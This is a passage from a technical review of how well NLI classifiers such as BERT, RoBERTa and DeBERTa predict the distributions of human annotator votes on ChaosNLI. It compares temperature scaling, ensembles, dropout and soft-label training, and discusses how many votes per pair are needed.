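Pavlick and Kwiatkowski tested the idea with BERT, a language model Google released in 2018. They trained a separate copy on each of their five datasets, leaving out the 100 pairs per dataset that people had rated on a slider. They divided the slider into equal parts to turn the ratings into labels. For datasets with three labels, the left third became contradiction, the middle third neutral and the right third entailment.

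The comparison of distributions covers only the 289 pairs where BERT's top label matched both the original label and the new majority label. This restriction favours BERT, since any remaining error must come from its probabilities and not from choosing the wrong label.

For comparison, the researchers drew as many random labels from BERT's probabilities as there were human ratings. If people's answers followed those probabilities, the human labels should have scored about the same as the random ones.

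| | Random labels from BERT's probabilities | Human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.03 | 0.37 |
| Log probability of the labels | −1.6 | −21.5 |

The 95% confidence interval for 0.37 runs from 0.33 to 0.42, so chance variation cannot explain the difference. The difference is even clearer in the second row, where a log probability of −1.6 corresponds to a chance of about one in five, and −21.5 to less than one in a billion.

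The figure of 0.03 is suspiciously low for a cross-entropy. In this comparison, the cross-entropy should equal the average entropy of BERT's predictions, which should have been higher because BERT nearly always spread its probability over several labels on RTE2. The reported measure may be KL divergence, which would be about 0.03 for samples of this size, but the conclusion is the same either way.

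BERT put nearly all its probability on one label for an SNLI pair that people disagreed about, apparently because they differed on whether two phrases referred to the same thing. It divided its probability on an RTE2 pair that people clearly agreed about. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski noticed that its confidence depended more on the dataset than on the pair. Its confidence was usually high on SNLI, where it matched 89% of the original labels, and low on RTE2, where it matched only 46%. The probabilities partly reflected how well the model had learned each dataset, which is a poor guide to how far people disagree on a particular pair.

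### Nine classifiers and a uniform guess

A year later, Nie and colleagues compared the predictions of nine classifiers with the 100 votes per example in ChaosNLI. The classifiers were all based on language models released between 2018 and 2020. For SNLI and MNLI, they were trained on both datasets together, which contain more than 900,000 pairs. The baseline gave each label the same probability.

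These are the results on the MNLI part, from the best KL divergence to the worst:

| Model | KL divergence | Jensen-Shannon distance | Accuracy on the new majority label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform guess | 0.356 | 0.302 | – |
| DistilBERT | 0.665 | 0.313 | 51% |
| BERT-base | 0.720 | 0.306 | 56% |
| RoBERTa-base | 0.781 | 0.307 | 59% |
| XLNet-base | 0.793 | 0.307 | 59% |
| BERT-large | 0.845 | 0.315 | 57% |
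| ALBERT | 0.862 | 0.316 | 59% |
| RoBERTa-large | 0.870 | 0.311 | 64% |
| XLNet-large | 0.882 | 0.312 | 62% |
| BART | 0.885 | 0.317 | 59% |

None of the nine models beat the uniform guess on either distance. The uniform guess ignores the sentences, but it is never very wrong, while a confident model can be. In one MNLI pair, the premise is "What changed?" and the hypothesis is "Nothing changed". Of 100 people, 4 chose entailment, 76 neutral and 20 contradiction. The unadjusted classifier in Zhou and colleagues' later study gave contradiction 99.2% and neutral 0.7%. Its KL on this pair is about 3.4, compared with 0.44 for the uniform guess. A few errors this large can make a model's average much worse.

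The classifiers did better on SNLI, where their KL was between 0.47 and 0.53, slightly better than the uniform guess at 0.55, and their Jensen-Shannon distance was clearly better. On αNLI, all nine had worse KL than the uniform guess, but eight had better Jensen-Shannon distance. The MNLI result is therefore the worst of the three, and the poor KL scores on αNLI come largely from overconfidence.

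On MNLI, a model's accuracy was a poor guide to how well its probabilities fitted the votes. DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT, had the lowest accuracy of the nine models but the best KL divergence. The large versions of BERT, XLNet and RoBERTa were all more accurate than the base versions but had worse KL. DistilBERT probably benefited from making less confident predictions, which reduced the penalty for wrong answers.

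Nie and colleagues conclude that there is no apparent correlation between accuracy and either distance. In their αNLI results, however, the four most accurate models also had the four lowest Jensen-Shannon distances. A model that gets a story wrong cannot easily predict how people will divide over it, so accuracy matters, but it isn't enough on its own.

### Accuracy on clear and contested pairs

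Nie and colleagues also divided the SNLI and MNLI pairs into five equal groups by the entropy of the human votes. Accuracy fell from about 0.9 in the group with the most agreement to about 0.5 in the group with the least. It fell similarly on αNLI, where random guessing would score 0.5.

Any predictor would show some of this drop, because no model can reliably match a majority label that would often change if different people voted. The group of examples with the least agreement starts at an entropy of about 1.2 bits, roughly that of a 50–45–5 split. If those were the true shares in the population, a new sample of 100 people would prefer the second label about 30% of the time.

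Close votes only partly explain this, however, because the Jensen-Shannon distance, which does not depend on which label narrowly won, also increased with disagreement. The classifiers reproduced consensus fairly well but were poor at recognising disagreement.

Nie and colleagues found that most of the remaining errors were on examples with low annotator agreement. They concluded that further gains in benchmark accuracy might mean only that models were getting better at guessing which label narrowly got the most votes.

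### Four ways to adjust the probabilities

Zhou and colleagues tried to get better distributions from the same classifier architecture. They used RoBERTa-large throughout and averaged the results of 10 training runs. Two of their four methods need no extra labels, and the other two use 100 examples with 100 votes each.

**Deep ensemble**

1. Train several copies of the classifier, each with a different random starting point and order of examples.
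2. Run every copy on the new sentence pair.
3. Average their probabilities.

**Monte Carlo dropout**

1. Train one classifier in the ordinary way.
2. Run it several times on the same pair, switching off a random selection of its internal units each time. Zhou and colleagues used the default rate of 10%.
3. Average the probabilities from these runs.

Both methods replace one prediction with an average over k versions of the network:

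q = (1/k) × Σⱼ qⱼ

Here qⱼ is the distribution that version j predicts. Averaging these distributions approximates a Bayesian average over all networks that fit the training data, weighted by how plausible each one is. Zhou and colleagues found that about 10 versions gave most of the benefit.

They compare drawing a network at random to drawing a person from a population with diverse opinions. But the networks all learn from the same labels, so nothing ensures that they disagree where people do. If one network assigns 99% to entailment and another assigns 99% to neutral, their average is close to an even split. If both assign 99% to entailment, the average is also 99%, even when people disagree about the example.

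**Re-calibration**

1. Train one classifier in the ordinary way.
2. Run it on the 100 examples with known vote shares and keep its raw scores.
3. Find the temperature T that gives the lowest total KL divergence on these examples.
4. Divide all future scores by T before applying softmax.

The adjusted probability of label i is

qᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

Zhou and colleagues print this formula without the exponentials, which must be a slip, because T would then cancel out.

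**Distribution distillation**

1. Choose one of the other methods as a teacher. Zhou and colleagues chose re-calibration.
2. Use the teacher to replace every single label in the training set with a predicted distribution.
3. Train a new classifier, the student, on these distributions.

A model generated the student's 942,854 training distributions for NLI, so the only human vote shares involved are the 100 used to set the teacher's temperature.

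| Method | Examples with vote shares | KL on αNLI | KL on SNLI | KL on MNLI | Accuracy on MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 0 | 0.814 | 0.466 | 0.802 | 63% |
| Deep ensemble | 0 | 0.657 | 0.421 | 0.732 | 63% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0 | 0.505 | 0.329 | 0.581 | 62% |
| Uniform guess | 0 | 0.406 | 0.546 | 0.356 | – |
| Distribution distillation | 100 | 0.165 | 0.180 | 0.188 | 64% |
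| Re-calibration | 100 | 0.162 | 0.173 | 0.187 | 63% |
| Estimated human bound | – | 0.037 | 0.041 | 0.038 | 86% |

The ensemble helped least, although it takes a lot of compute to train. Zhou and colleagues suspect that its members were too similar because they all started from the same pretrained language model. Dropout did better with only one trained network, but on MNLI it still did worse than a uniform guess.

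Zhou and colleagues also used the 100 examples to choose a better dropout rate. On MNLI, a rate of 30% lowered KL to 0.330, but switching off that many units made the network less certain by damaging it, and accuracy fell from 62% to 50%.

Re-calibration had the best KL on all three datasets. Distillation was slightly better on Jensen-Shannon distance (0.197 against 0.202 on MNLI), but it required training a new model on the whole relabelled dataset.

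### Why one temperature helps so much

The unadjusted classifier was overconfident on a large share of the pairs, and a temperature above 1 reduces its confidence on every pair. Suppose the raw scores for three labels are 8, 4 and 0. Softmax turns them into probabilities of about 98%, 2% and 0.03%. Dividing the scores by a temperature of 4 gives 2, 1 and 0, and the probabilities become 67%, 24% and 9%. The less likely labels get more of the probability because the gaps between the scores are smaller.

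KL penalises overconfidence heavily, which makes the improvement from re-calibration look especially large. On MNLI, re-calibration reduced KL by about three-quarters but the Jensen-Shannon distance by only a third, from 0.302 to 0.202. The estimated human bound for this distance is 0.070, so a large part of the error remained.

A uniform guess is the vaguest possible prediction, and its KL on MNLI is nearly twice that of the re-calibrated model, so re-calibration did more than make every prediction vague. The re-calibrated model closed about half the gap between the uniform guess and the human bound. The scores of a classifier trained on single labels therefore contain information about how people will vote, but the extreme probabilities in unadjusted softmax output obscure much of it.

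### What a temperature cannot fix

Re-calibration divides all the scores by the same positive number, which does not change their order. The highest-scoring label stays the same even when it is wrong, so accuracy does not change. For the pair about what changed, a temperature of 4 would turn the probabilities into about 12% entailment, 20% neutral and 68% contradiction. KL would fall from 3.4 to 0.73, which is still worse than a uniform guess because 76 people chose neutral.

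A temperature also cannot separate a disputed pair from a clear one if the model gives both the same scores. Suppose people split 50–50 between neutral and entailment on one such pair and 93–7 on the other. At any temperature, the model then makes the same prediction for both. The best shared prediction is 71.5% neutral, which gives an average KL of about 0.12, so even the best temperature would leave an error well above the human bound.

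With only two labels, as in αNLI, re-calibration cannot change the ranking of examples by uncertainty. The entropy of a prediction depends only on the gap between its two scores, and dividing every gap by the temperature T keeps the gaps in the same order. With three labels, the ranking can change, but only because of how each model's three scores are spaced.

Zhou and colleagues found signs of these limits. Of the 100 MNLI pairs they examined, most of the 10 that the unadjusted model predicted worst were still among the 10 worst after re-calibration. When they sorted the predictions by entropy, the re-calibrated model's curve was above the human curve, so the model predicted too much disagreement overall. The curves for the single model, the ensemble and dropout were all below the human curve.

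A better choice of temperature would barely have helped. Zhou and colleagues also fitted T directly on the MNLI test data, which gives the lowest KL the method can achieve there, and got 0.1872, compared with 0.1873 when they used the 100 separate examples.

### How much labelled data does re-calibration need?

Re-calibration fits only one number, so it needs little data. With 10 examples instead of 100, KL on MNLI rose only from 0.187 to 0.194. On SNLI it rose from 0.173 to 0.198.

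The kind of label the examples have matters more. When Zhou and colleagues kept all 100 examples but used only the majority labels, KL on MNLI was 0.370. That is less than half the unadjusted model's 0.802, but about twice the KL with vote shares and slightly worse than a uniform guess.

*Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (Tao, Luo and colleagues, 2026) explains why majority labels lead to a temperature that is too low. Suppose people split 60–40 on a pair, and the model gives 90% to the more popular label. If the target is the majority label, the loss falls as that probability rises towards 100%, which pulls the temperature down. If the target is the vote shares, the loss falls as the probability drops towards 60%, which pulls the temperature up. Majority labels push the temperature up only when the model chooses the wrong label, so the fitted temperature corrects for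 the model's mistakes but not for people's disagreement.

*Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (Dogah, 2026) found that temperatures fitted to ChaosNLI vote shares were about 2.2 to 3.5 times as high as those fitted to majority labels. It tested DistilBERT, BERT-base and BERT-large, which were only 50% to 53% accurate on the MNLI part of ChaosNLI. The results support the direction of the effect, but the ratios may not apply to more accurate classifiers.

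On αNLI, majority labels worked almost as well as vote shares, with a KL of 0.163 against 0.162, probably because people agree on most αNLI examples and the majority label is therefore close to the full distribution. The SNLI and MNLI pairs were specially selected, so a temperature fitted to them partly corrects for that selection and would probably make a classifier too uncertain on ordinary pairs from the same datasets.

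One vote per pair can be enough to fit a temperature. Tao and colleagues fitted one on about half of the SNLI and MNLI pairs in ChaosNLI, using either all 100 votes per pair or one drawn at random. On the other half, the two temperatures gave the same cross-entropy to three decimal places for both classifiers tested. This result supports the theoretical argument for single labels. One reader's vote is a poor estimate of a pair's vote shares, but the errors largely cancel out over 1,500 pairs, and a single temperature is too simple to fit the individual votes.

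### Does the improvement carry over to other data?

Zhou and colleagues tested their NLI models on 297 of Pavlick and Kwiatkowski's pairs, from RTE2, JOCI and DNC, which none of the models had trained on. They converted the slider ratings to three labels, as in the BERT test.

| Method | KL divergence | Jensen-Shannon distance |
|---|---|---|
| Single model | 0.673 | 0.286 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.509 | 0.270 |
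| Re-calibrated on SNLI pairs | 0.293 | 0.247 |
| Re-calibrated on MNLI pairs | 0.293 | 0.258 |

The methods ranked in the same order as before, so the benefit does not depend on having vote shares from the same dataset. But the KL of 0.293 is well above the 0.187 on MNLI. The temperatures came from contested pairs, while Pavlick and Kwiatkowski did not select their pairs for disagreement, so the re-calibrated models may have been too uncertain. The sentences were also of unfamiliar kinds.

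Fifty annotators rated each of these pairs, not 100 as the paper states, and an average of 39 ratings per pair remained after filtering. By the approximation for sampling error, having 39 ratings instead of 100 raises the lowest achievable KL from about 0.01 to 0.026, which is far too little to explain the gap.

### How newer classifiers compare

The experiments by Pavlick and Kwiatkowski, Nie and colleagues, and Zhou and colleagues date from 2019 to 2022, and recent studies have tested newer classifiers on ChaosNLI, usually with the SNLI and MNLI pairs combined. Tao and colleagues compared RoBERTa-large with DeBERTa-v3-base, a newer but smaller model, both trained on MNLI.

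The first row averages Zhou and colleagues' results over their SNLI and MNLI test pairs. They report cross-entropy. Subtracting the average entropy of the human votes, about 0.65 nats for the combined pairs, gives an approximate KL divergence.

| Classifier | Unadjusted | Temperature from majority labels | Temperature from vote shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large (Zhou and colleagues) | 0.64 | 0.37 | 0.18 |
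| RoBERTa-large (Tao and colleagues) | 0.73 | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| DeBERTa-v3-base (Tao and colleagues) | 1.50 | 0.25 | 0.23 |

A uniform guess would score about 0.45. The newer classifier was more overconfident than RoBERTa before adjustment and no better after it. The comparison with the first row isn't exact, because Zhou and colleagues also trained on SNLI and fitted a separate temperature for each dataset. Majority labels did much less harm in Tao and colleagues' experiment, perhaps because these differences affected how often each model was wrong. Still, the table gives no evidence that a newer classifier captures the distribution by default.

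A more flexible adjustment helped a little. Instead of dividing all the scores by one number, Tao and colleagues multiplied them by a 3 × 3 matrix and added a constant for each label, fitting 12 numbers in total. This can correct a general bias, such as giving contradiction too much probability, and can change which label comes first. Fitting the adjustment to vote shares reduced the approximate KL to 0.19 for both classifiers. It did about as well as a single temperature when fitted to majority labels, so the extra flexibility helped little without information about disagreement.

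*Calibrate, Don't Retrain* (2026) reports a similar pattern for judgements of cyberbullying severity. A temperature fitted without label distributions closed half of the gap between the model and the human distribution, and an adjustment with 12 parameters fitted to label distributions closed 67% of it.

Tao and colleagues also tried calculating a separate temperature for each pair from the model's scores, but this did no better than one temperature for all pairs. They fitted this method only to majority labels, so the test does not show whether separate temperatures would help if fitted to vote shares.

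Another option is to train directly on contested pairs, still with one label each. Kohli (2026), in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, took a DeBERTa-v3-base model already trained on NLI and trained it further on the majority labels of 2,179 ChaosNLI pairs. Its KL on 467 other pairs was 0.226, much better than that of the unadjusted models in the table, probably because contested pairs that look alike often have different majority labels, which discourages confident predictions. RoBERTa-large reached only 0.356 with the same training. Each of these majority labels came from 100 votes, so this method still requires collecting many votes per pair.

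Kohli's DeBERTa model was still worst where people disagreed most. Its KL was 0.158 on the third of pairs with the most agreement, 0.222 on the middle third and 0.299 on the third with the least. The correlation between the entropy of its predictions and that of the human votes was 0.487. Re-calibrating the model with majority labels improved KL to 0.212 but left the correlation almost unchanged at 0.491. The fitted temperature was only about 1.05, so the predictions changed little and this was a weak test of what re-calibration can do.

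A simpler classifier captured disagreement less well. Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2025), in *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, trained a small network on ChaosNLI's majority labels, using fixed numerical representations of the text from an OpenAI model. Its predictions had a KL of 0.367 and an entropy correlation of 0.130. Training did not update the text representations, so this result is a poor guide to what a fully trained classifier can do.

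Kohli's best results came from training the same DeBERTa model on the vote shares of the 2,179 pairs instead of their majority labels, which reduced KL to 0.136 and raised the entropy correlation to 0.643.

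## What does training on many labels per example add, and how many labels are enough?

Kohli's improvement came from changing the training target while keeping the same network. Ordinary training gives each pair a target such as (1, 0, 0). Soft-label training uses the human label distribution instead, for instance (0.6, 0.4, 0), with the usual cross-entropy loss:

L = −Σᵢ pᵢ ln qᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of annotators who chose label i, and qᵢ is the model's probability for it. Minimising KL divergence instead has the same effect on training.

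### How the target changes training on a 60–40 pair

Suppose 60% of annotators chose entailment and 40% neutral, and the model currently gives these labels 80% and 20%. Each training step changes the raw scores according to the gradient of the loss, which for a softmax classifier is

∂L/∂zᵢ = qᵢ − pᵢ

A positive gradient lowers a label's score, and a negative one raises it.

| Target | Gradient for entailment | Gradient for neutral | Effect on the model |
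|---|---|---|---|
| Majority label | 0.8 − 1 = −0.2 | 0.2 − 0 = 0.2 | More confident in entailment |
| Vote shares | 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 | 0.2 − 0.4 = −0.2 | Less confident in entailment |

The two targets push the model in opposite directions, just as they do when researchers fit a temperature.

Single labels can have the same effect as vote shares if they come from different annotators. If each training step uses one randomly chosen annotator's label, the gradient for entailment is −0.2 in 60% of steps and 0.8 in the other 40%. The average gradient is 0.6 × (−0.2) + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.2 and the average loss is about 0.78, both the same as with the vote shares.

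*Same Target, Different Basins* (Gheibi and Ghazizadeh, 2026) proves this for any number of labels. Its experiments used only photographs, and it lists ChaosNLI as untested, so only the proof applies directly to NLI. But the proof assumes that a new label is drawn each time the model trains on an example, whereas most SNLI and MNLI training pairs keep the same label throughout training.

### 180 pairs with a thousand labels each

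An early test of soft labels in NLI, *Soft Label Memorization-Generalization for Natural Language Inference* (Lalor, Wu and Yu, 2017), used only 180 SNLI pairs, each with labels from 1,000 online workers. In one pair, people are inspecting a bicycle's front tyre, and the hypothesis is that a group of people is near a bike. In another, a boy laughs as he reaches for a balloon, and the hypothesis is that he plays with it. The SNLI label for both is entailment, but 86% of workers chose entailment for the bicycle pair and only 66% for the balloon pair.

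Lalor and colleagues trained three neural networks on SNLI's single labels and added the 180 soft labels, either after every pass through the data or in separate rounds. They measured accuracy on SNLI's test set but did not measure how closely the predictions matched human distributions.

| Training data | LSTM | NSE | ESIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI's single labels | 76.7% | 84.6% | 87.7% |
| With 180,000 more single-label pairs from MNLI | 76.9% | 84.8% | 87.1% |
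| With all 180,000 votes as separate examples | 75.7% | 84.0% | 87.7% |
| With 180 soft labels (best of four versions) | 77.4% | 85.1% | 87.9% |

The gains of 0.2 to 0.7 points are small. With about 10,000 test pairs, each accuracy figure has a standard error of 0.3 to 0.4 points. Choosing the best of four versions by test accuracy also makes the method look better than it is.

Adding the votes as separate examples lowered accuracy for two of the networks, although the average gradient for each pair should match that of a soft label. The likely reason is that the 180 pairs had too much weight, since 1,000 copies of each made them about a quarter of the training data.

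Lalor and colleagues also tested how many workers were necessary by drawing workers at random and comparing the resulting distributions with those from all 1,000. The average KL divergence dropped quickly and was very low by 15 or 20 workers. This agrees with the approximation for sampling error, which gives about 0.05 nats for 20 votes.

They then retrained the LSTM with soft labels from only 20 workers, and its accuracy averaged 76.9% over ten runs. The LSTM had scored 76.7% both with soft labels from all 1,000 workers and without any soft labels. The comparison therefore shows that 20 workers give a good estimate of a distribution, but not that 20 are enough to get the benefit of training on that distribution.

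### Using the five votes that already exist

SNLI and MNLI already include five votes for each validated pair, so researchers can make soft labels from them without collecting new ones. In *Embracing Ambiguity*, Meissner, Thumwanit and colleagues (2021) first trained BERT-base on the two datasets' gold labels. They then trained it further on 36,200 validated pairs that were not in ChaosNLI, using either the gold labels or the shares of the five votes, and tested it on ChaosNLI.

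| Training | JS distance, SNLI | JS distance, MNLI | Accuracy, SNLI | Accuracy, MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training only | 0.238 | 0.335 | 75.0% | 55.7% |
| Further training on gold labels | 0.231 | 0.302 | 75.0% | 56.6% |
| Further training on vote shares | 0.189 | 0.262 | 75.5% | 58.1% |

The last two rows can be compared fairly because their models were trained on the same pairs. On MNLI, nearly half of the improvement in distance came from the further training itself and the rest from the vote shares. On SNLI, most of the improvement came from the vote shares. Even five noisy votes therefore contain useful information that the gold label leaves out.

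Five votes cost five times as much as one when researchers have to pay for them. Meissner and colleagues concede that, for the same total number of labels, training on more pairs with gold labels would probably work better, but they did not test this.

### Replacing 5,000 single labels

Zhang, Gong and Choi (2021), in *Learning with Different Amounts of Annotation*, compared training sets with the same total number of labels. With 150,000 labels, one set had 150,000 pairs with one label each, and the other had 145,000 pairs with one label and 500 with ten. With 6,000 labels, one set had 6,000 pairs with one label each, and the other had 1,000 pairs with one label and 500 with ten.

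RoBERTa was trained first on the pairs with one label each, then on the pairs with ten. The test data was 500 ChaosNLI pairs from each source, and accuracy was measured against the majority label among each pair's 100 votes.

| Total labels | Training set | KL, SNLI | KL, MNLI | Accuracy, SNLI | Accuracy, MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150,000 | Single labels only | 0.548 | 0.572 | 67.0% | 57.8% |
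| 150,000 | With 500 ten-label pairs | 0.227 | 0.216 | 72.2% | 64.6% |
| 6,000 | Single labels only | 0.556 | 0.753 | 62.6% | 52.6% |
| 6,000 | With 500 ten-label pairs | 0.496 | 0.414 | 62.9% | 53.1% |

An earlier preprint by the same researchers, *Capturing Label Distribution* (2021), lists a KL of 0.753 for the 150,000-label MNLI baseline, with otherwise identical scores. One of the two KL figures is probably a misprint, but the improvement is large with either figure.

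The order of training mattered. When Zhang and colleagues shuffled the 500 soft-labelled pairs in with the other 145,000, KL on MNLI fell only to 0.370, because so few training examples had soft labels. Training on the 500 pairs last lowered it to 0.216.

The improvement may not come only from having more labels per pair, because the two training sets also differed in other ways. The pairs with ten labels came from ChaosNLI, so they were contested pairs like those in the test data. Their labels also came from readers, while most single labels came from the people who wrote the hypotheses. Kohli's DeBERTa model reached a KL of 0.226 after training on the majority labels of contested pairs, so the choice of pairs could explain part of the improvement.

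Finding contested pairs also costs money. Only about 15% of validated pairs in SNLI and MNLI qualified for ChaosNLI, so someone starting from scratch would have to check over 3,300 pairs to find 500. At five labels per pair, this would take nearly 17,000 labels, over three times the 5,000 counted in the experiment.

Zhang and colleagues also compared soft-label training with re-calibration, using a larger set of single labels. On MNLI, re-calibration gave a KL of 0.324 and training on ten-label pairs gave 0.180. However, they chose the temperature to match the model's average entropy to the human average, not to minimise KL. Zhou and colleagues reached 0.187 by fitting a temperature to 100 soft-labelled examples, although they used a larger version of RoBERTa and different test pairs. Soft-label training may therefore have only a small advantage in KL. Its advantage in accuracy is clearer,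 because accuracy rose from 60% to 69% and adjusting the temperature cannot change which label the model ranks first.

Soft-label training also reduced how much the model split its probability between entailment and contradiction, an implausible combination. In Zhang and colleagues' preprint, the less popular of these two labels received 3% of the human votes on average. The model gave it 6% after they smoothed all its predictions by the same amount, but only 4% after they trained it on pairs with ten labels each.

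### From 3 to 100 labels per pair

Zhang and colleagues found no meaningful difference between 5, 10 and 20 labels per pair. In May 2026, Kohli published a more detailed test. For each training pair, Kohli drew between 3 and 50 of the 100 votes at random, trained DeBERTa on the share of those votes each label received, and tested it on other pairs. Each result for 3 to 50 votes is an average over 25 runs. The percentages are percentages of the improvement from training on all 100 votes instead of majority labels.

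| Votes per training pair | KL divergence | Share of improvement | Entropy correlation | Share of improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority label only | 0.232 | 0% | 0.482 | 0% |
| 3 | 0.154 | 81% | 0.569 | 51% |
| 5 | 0.149 | 85% | 0.588 | 62% |
| 10 | 0.144 | 91% | 0.608 | 74% |
| 20 | 0.140 | 94% | 0.633 | 89% |
| 50 | 0.137 | 98% | 0.648 | 98% |
| 100 | 0.135 | 100% | 0.652 | 100% |

Three votes kept as shares were more useful for training than all 100 votes reduced to a majority label.

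About 10 votes per pair give most of the improvement in KL, while entropy correlation needs 20 to 50. RoBERTa-large showed the same pattern. With three votes per pair, it gained 86% of the possible improvement in KL but only 54% of the improvement in entropy correlation.

### Why the two measures level off at different points

KL divergence depends heavily on the probability of the most popular label, which a few votes are enough to estimate fairly well. The entropy correlation depends on the less popular labels too.

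Three votes give a poor estimate of how much readers disagree. In an invented example, readers split 90–10 on one pair and 60–40 on another, so the true entropies are 0.47 and 0.97 bits. Three votes for two labels can only be unanimous or split 2–1, giving an entropy of 0 or 0.92. The vote will be unanimous 73% of the time for the 90–10 pair and 28% of the time for the 60–40 pair, so the entropies from three votes are often equal or in the wrong order. In Kohli's data, the entropy of three votes correlated at only 0.44 with the entropy of all 100, compared with 0.74 for 10 votes and 0.85 for 20.

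A model can also improve its KL without any information about which pairs are contested. Kohli tested this with label smoothing, which took 20% of the probability from the majority label and spread it evenly over all three labels, so (1, 0, 0) became about (0.87, 0.07, 0.07) for every pair. Without extra votes, this reduced KL from 0.226 to 0.175, more than half of the improvement from soft labels in that experiment. The entropy correlation did not improve (0.487 before and 0.483 after), because smoothing makes every target equally uncertain.

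The effect on individual pairs shows the cost of treating them all alike:

| Training target | KL, most agreement | KL, middle third | KL, least agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority label | 0.158 | 0.222 | 0.299 |
| 30% smoothing | 0.177 | 0.177 | 0.177 |
| 50% smoothing | 0.265 | 0.196 | 0.143 |
| Shares of 100 votes | 0.121 | 0.121 | 0.167 |

Heavy smoothing did slightly better than soft labels where people disagreed most, but more than twice as badly where they agreed.

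Smoothing is more useful when combined with real votes. If ten votes split 6–4–0, a target of zero for contradiction is probably too low, since a few people in a larger group might choose it. Kohli added a third of a vote to each label, which turns this split into about (0.58, 0.39, 0.03). In a set of runs with ten votes per pair, this lowered KL from 0.150 to 0.137, close to the 0.136 reached with 100 votes. The entropy correlation rose from 0.594 to 0.617, still below the 0.640 reached with 100 votes.

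Kohli's exact thresholds may not apply elsewhere, because all the pairs were contested and the model had already trained on several NLI datasets. Kohli also reduced the number of votes only for the training pairs, and decided when to stop training using 467 other pairs with all 100 votes. A developer with only ten votes for every pair might therefore do slightly worse.

Soft labels still did better when training and testing used different votes. When Kohli trained on 80 votes per pair and tested against the other 20, soft labels gave a KL divergence of 0.171, compared with 0.212 for the best smoothed labels.

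### More examples or more labels per example?

Kohli kept the same pairs throughout, so the study does not show whether nine extra votes on one pair help more than one vote on each of nine new pairs. The paper calls the best way to divide a budget an open question.

Gruber, Hechinger and colleagues (2024) studied a related trade-off in *More Labels or Cases?*, using the SNLI part of ChaosNLI. Their statistical model assumes that every pair has one hidden true class and that each class produces votes in fixed proportions. For a pair whose true class is neutral, for example, the estimated proportions were 79% neutral, 14% entailment and 7% contradiction. From these proportions, they calculated the boundaries at which a pair's votes make one class more probable than another.

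They then repeated the analysis on random samples of different sizes to see how much the borders moved. Two of their designs used 5,000 votes each. The borders were unstable with five votes on each of 1,000 pairs, while with 100 votes on each of 50 pairs they varied but were close to the full-data result on average. The borders were fairly stable with 25 votes per pair, and having more than 50 added little.

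Gruber and colleagues conclude that dataset builders should focus on more labels per pair. This is good advice for estimating their model, which has only eight free parameters and never uses the sentences. But a classifier has to learn how wording affects people's judgements, and 50 pairs cover very little of a language's variety. The study did not train any classifiers, so its conclusion may not hold for them.

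A simple calculation gives the opposite answer. Suppose a model has to learn the average share of people who choose entailment on a group of similar pairs. Let τ² be the variance of the true share between pairs, and σ² the average variance of single votes on the same pair. With M pairs and n votes each, the total is B = M × n votes, and the variance of the estimated average is

(τ² + σ²/n) / M = (nτ² + σ²) / B

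For a fixed total of B votes, the error grows with the number of votes per pair, n, so one vote per pair is best. If the variance between pairs (τ²) is 0.05 and the variance between readers of the same pair (σ²) is 0.20, then 1,000 pairs with one vote each give a typical error of 1.6 percentage points, while 100 pairs with ten votes each give 2.6. More votes on the same pair reduce only the noise from readers, while new pairs also reduce the noise from which sentences were chosen.

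The answer changes if new pairs are expensive. Suppose that writing or finding a pair costs as much as c votes. The best number of votes per pair is then

n = √(c × σ² / τ²)

With the same variances, this is 4 votes if a pair costs as much as 4 votes, and 10 votes if a pair costs as much as 25 votes.

The calculation also assumes that the model averages over similar pairs rather than memorising each label. This is reasonable for a model with very few parameters. Tao and colleagues could fit a single temperature as well with one vote per pair as with 100. Large networks can memorise single votes, which is a reason to collect several votes for at least some pairs.

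Zhang and colleagues also trained models with only 1,000 labels in total. On SNLI, 500 pairs with two labels each gave a KL of 0.453, compared with 0.467 for 1,000 pairs with one label each. The difference is small, and they warn that it may not hold in other settings.

For a developer who already has a large single-label dataset, the most promising way to spend new money is therefore to collect about ten votes each for some contested pairs. The evidence does not show that this is the best way to build a dataset from scratch. A fair test would take all the pairs from one source and all the votes from one group of readers, and vary only the number of votes per pair. Test data needs many votes per pair, because with few, even a perfect model gets a poor score.

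### Asking each annotator for probabilities

Getting more information from each annotator can also reduce the number of annotators needed. Collins, Bhatt and Weller (2022) tried this in *Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator*, using photographs in ten categories. Annotators gave the most likely category and its probability, could do the same for a second category, and marked any categories they considered impossible.

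Averaging detailed answers from about six people gave training labels that worked roughly as well as single choices from about 51 people. But each detailed answer took a median of 32 seconds, compared with 1.8 seconds for a single choice. In this form, the method therefore took more working time, about 192 seconds per image instead of 92, though it could help when suitable annotators are hard to find.

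Collins and colleagues estimated that asking only for the top category and its probability would take about 77 seconds for six people, with slightly worse results. The extra time might be smaller in NLI, because there are only three labels and annotators spend much of their time reading the sentences. ChaosNLI's annotators already needed 10 to 13 seconds per example.

Asking each annotator for probabilities can reduce the number of annotators needed, by an amount that depends on why people disagree. If everyone is undecided between two labels, one person who answers "50–50" provides as much information as many people who each pick one at random. But if people fall into two confident camps, each person will give 100% to one label, and researchers will still need many annotators to estimate the size of each camp. Most LiveNLI responses contained only one label, so the reduction may be modest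 in NLI. Collins and colleagues partly avoided this problem by asking annotators to consider how 100 other people might respond.

NLI researchers have tried simpler versions of the idea. In LiveNLI, Jiang and colleagues combined the labels people chose into a distribution, such as 40% entailment, 30% neutral and 30% contradiction for the pair about George Stephanopoulos. But the dataset is small, and people did not say how likely they thought each label was.

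Meissner and colleagues converted UNLI's probability ratings into label distributions. A rating of 0% became contradiction, 50% neutral and 100% entailment, and values in between were split between the two nearest labels. The conversion does not match how people use the labels. SNLI labels as neutral both "A man is performing on stage", for the man singing into a microphone, and the hypothesis about the national anthem. The first had an average rating of 84%, which becomes 68% entailment and 32% neutral. The second had a rating of 0.6%, which becomes almost 99% contradiction.

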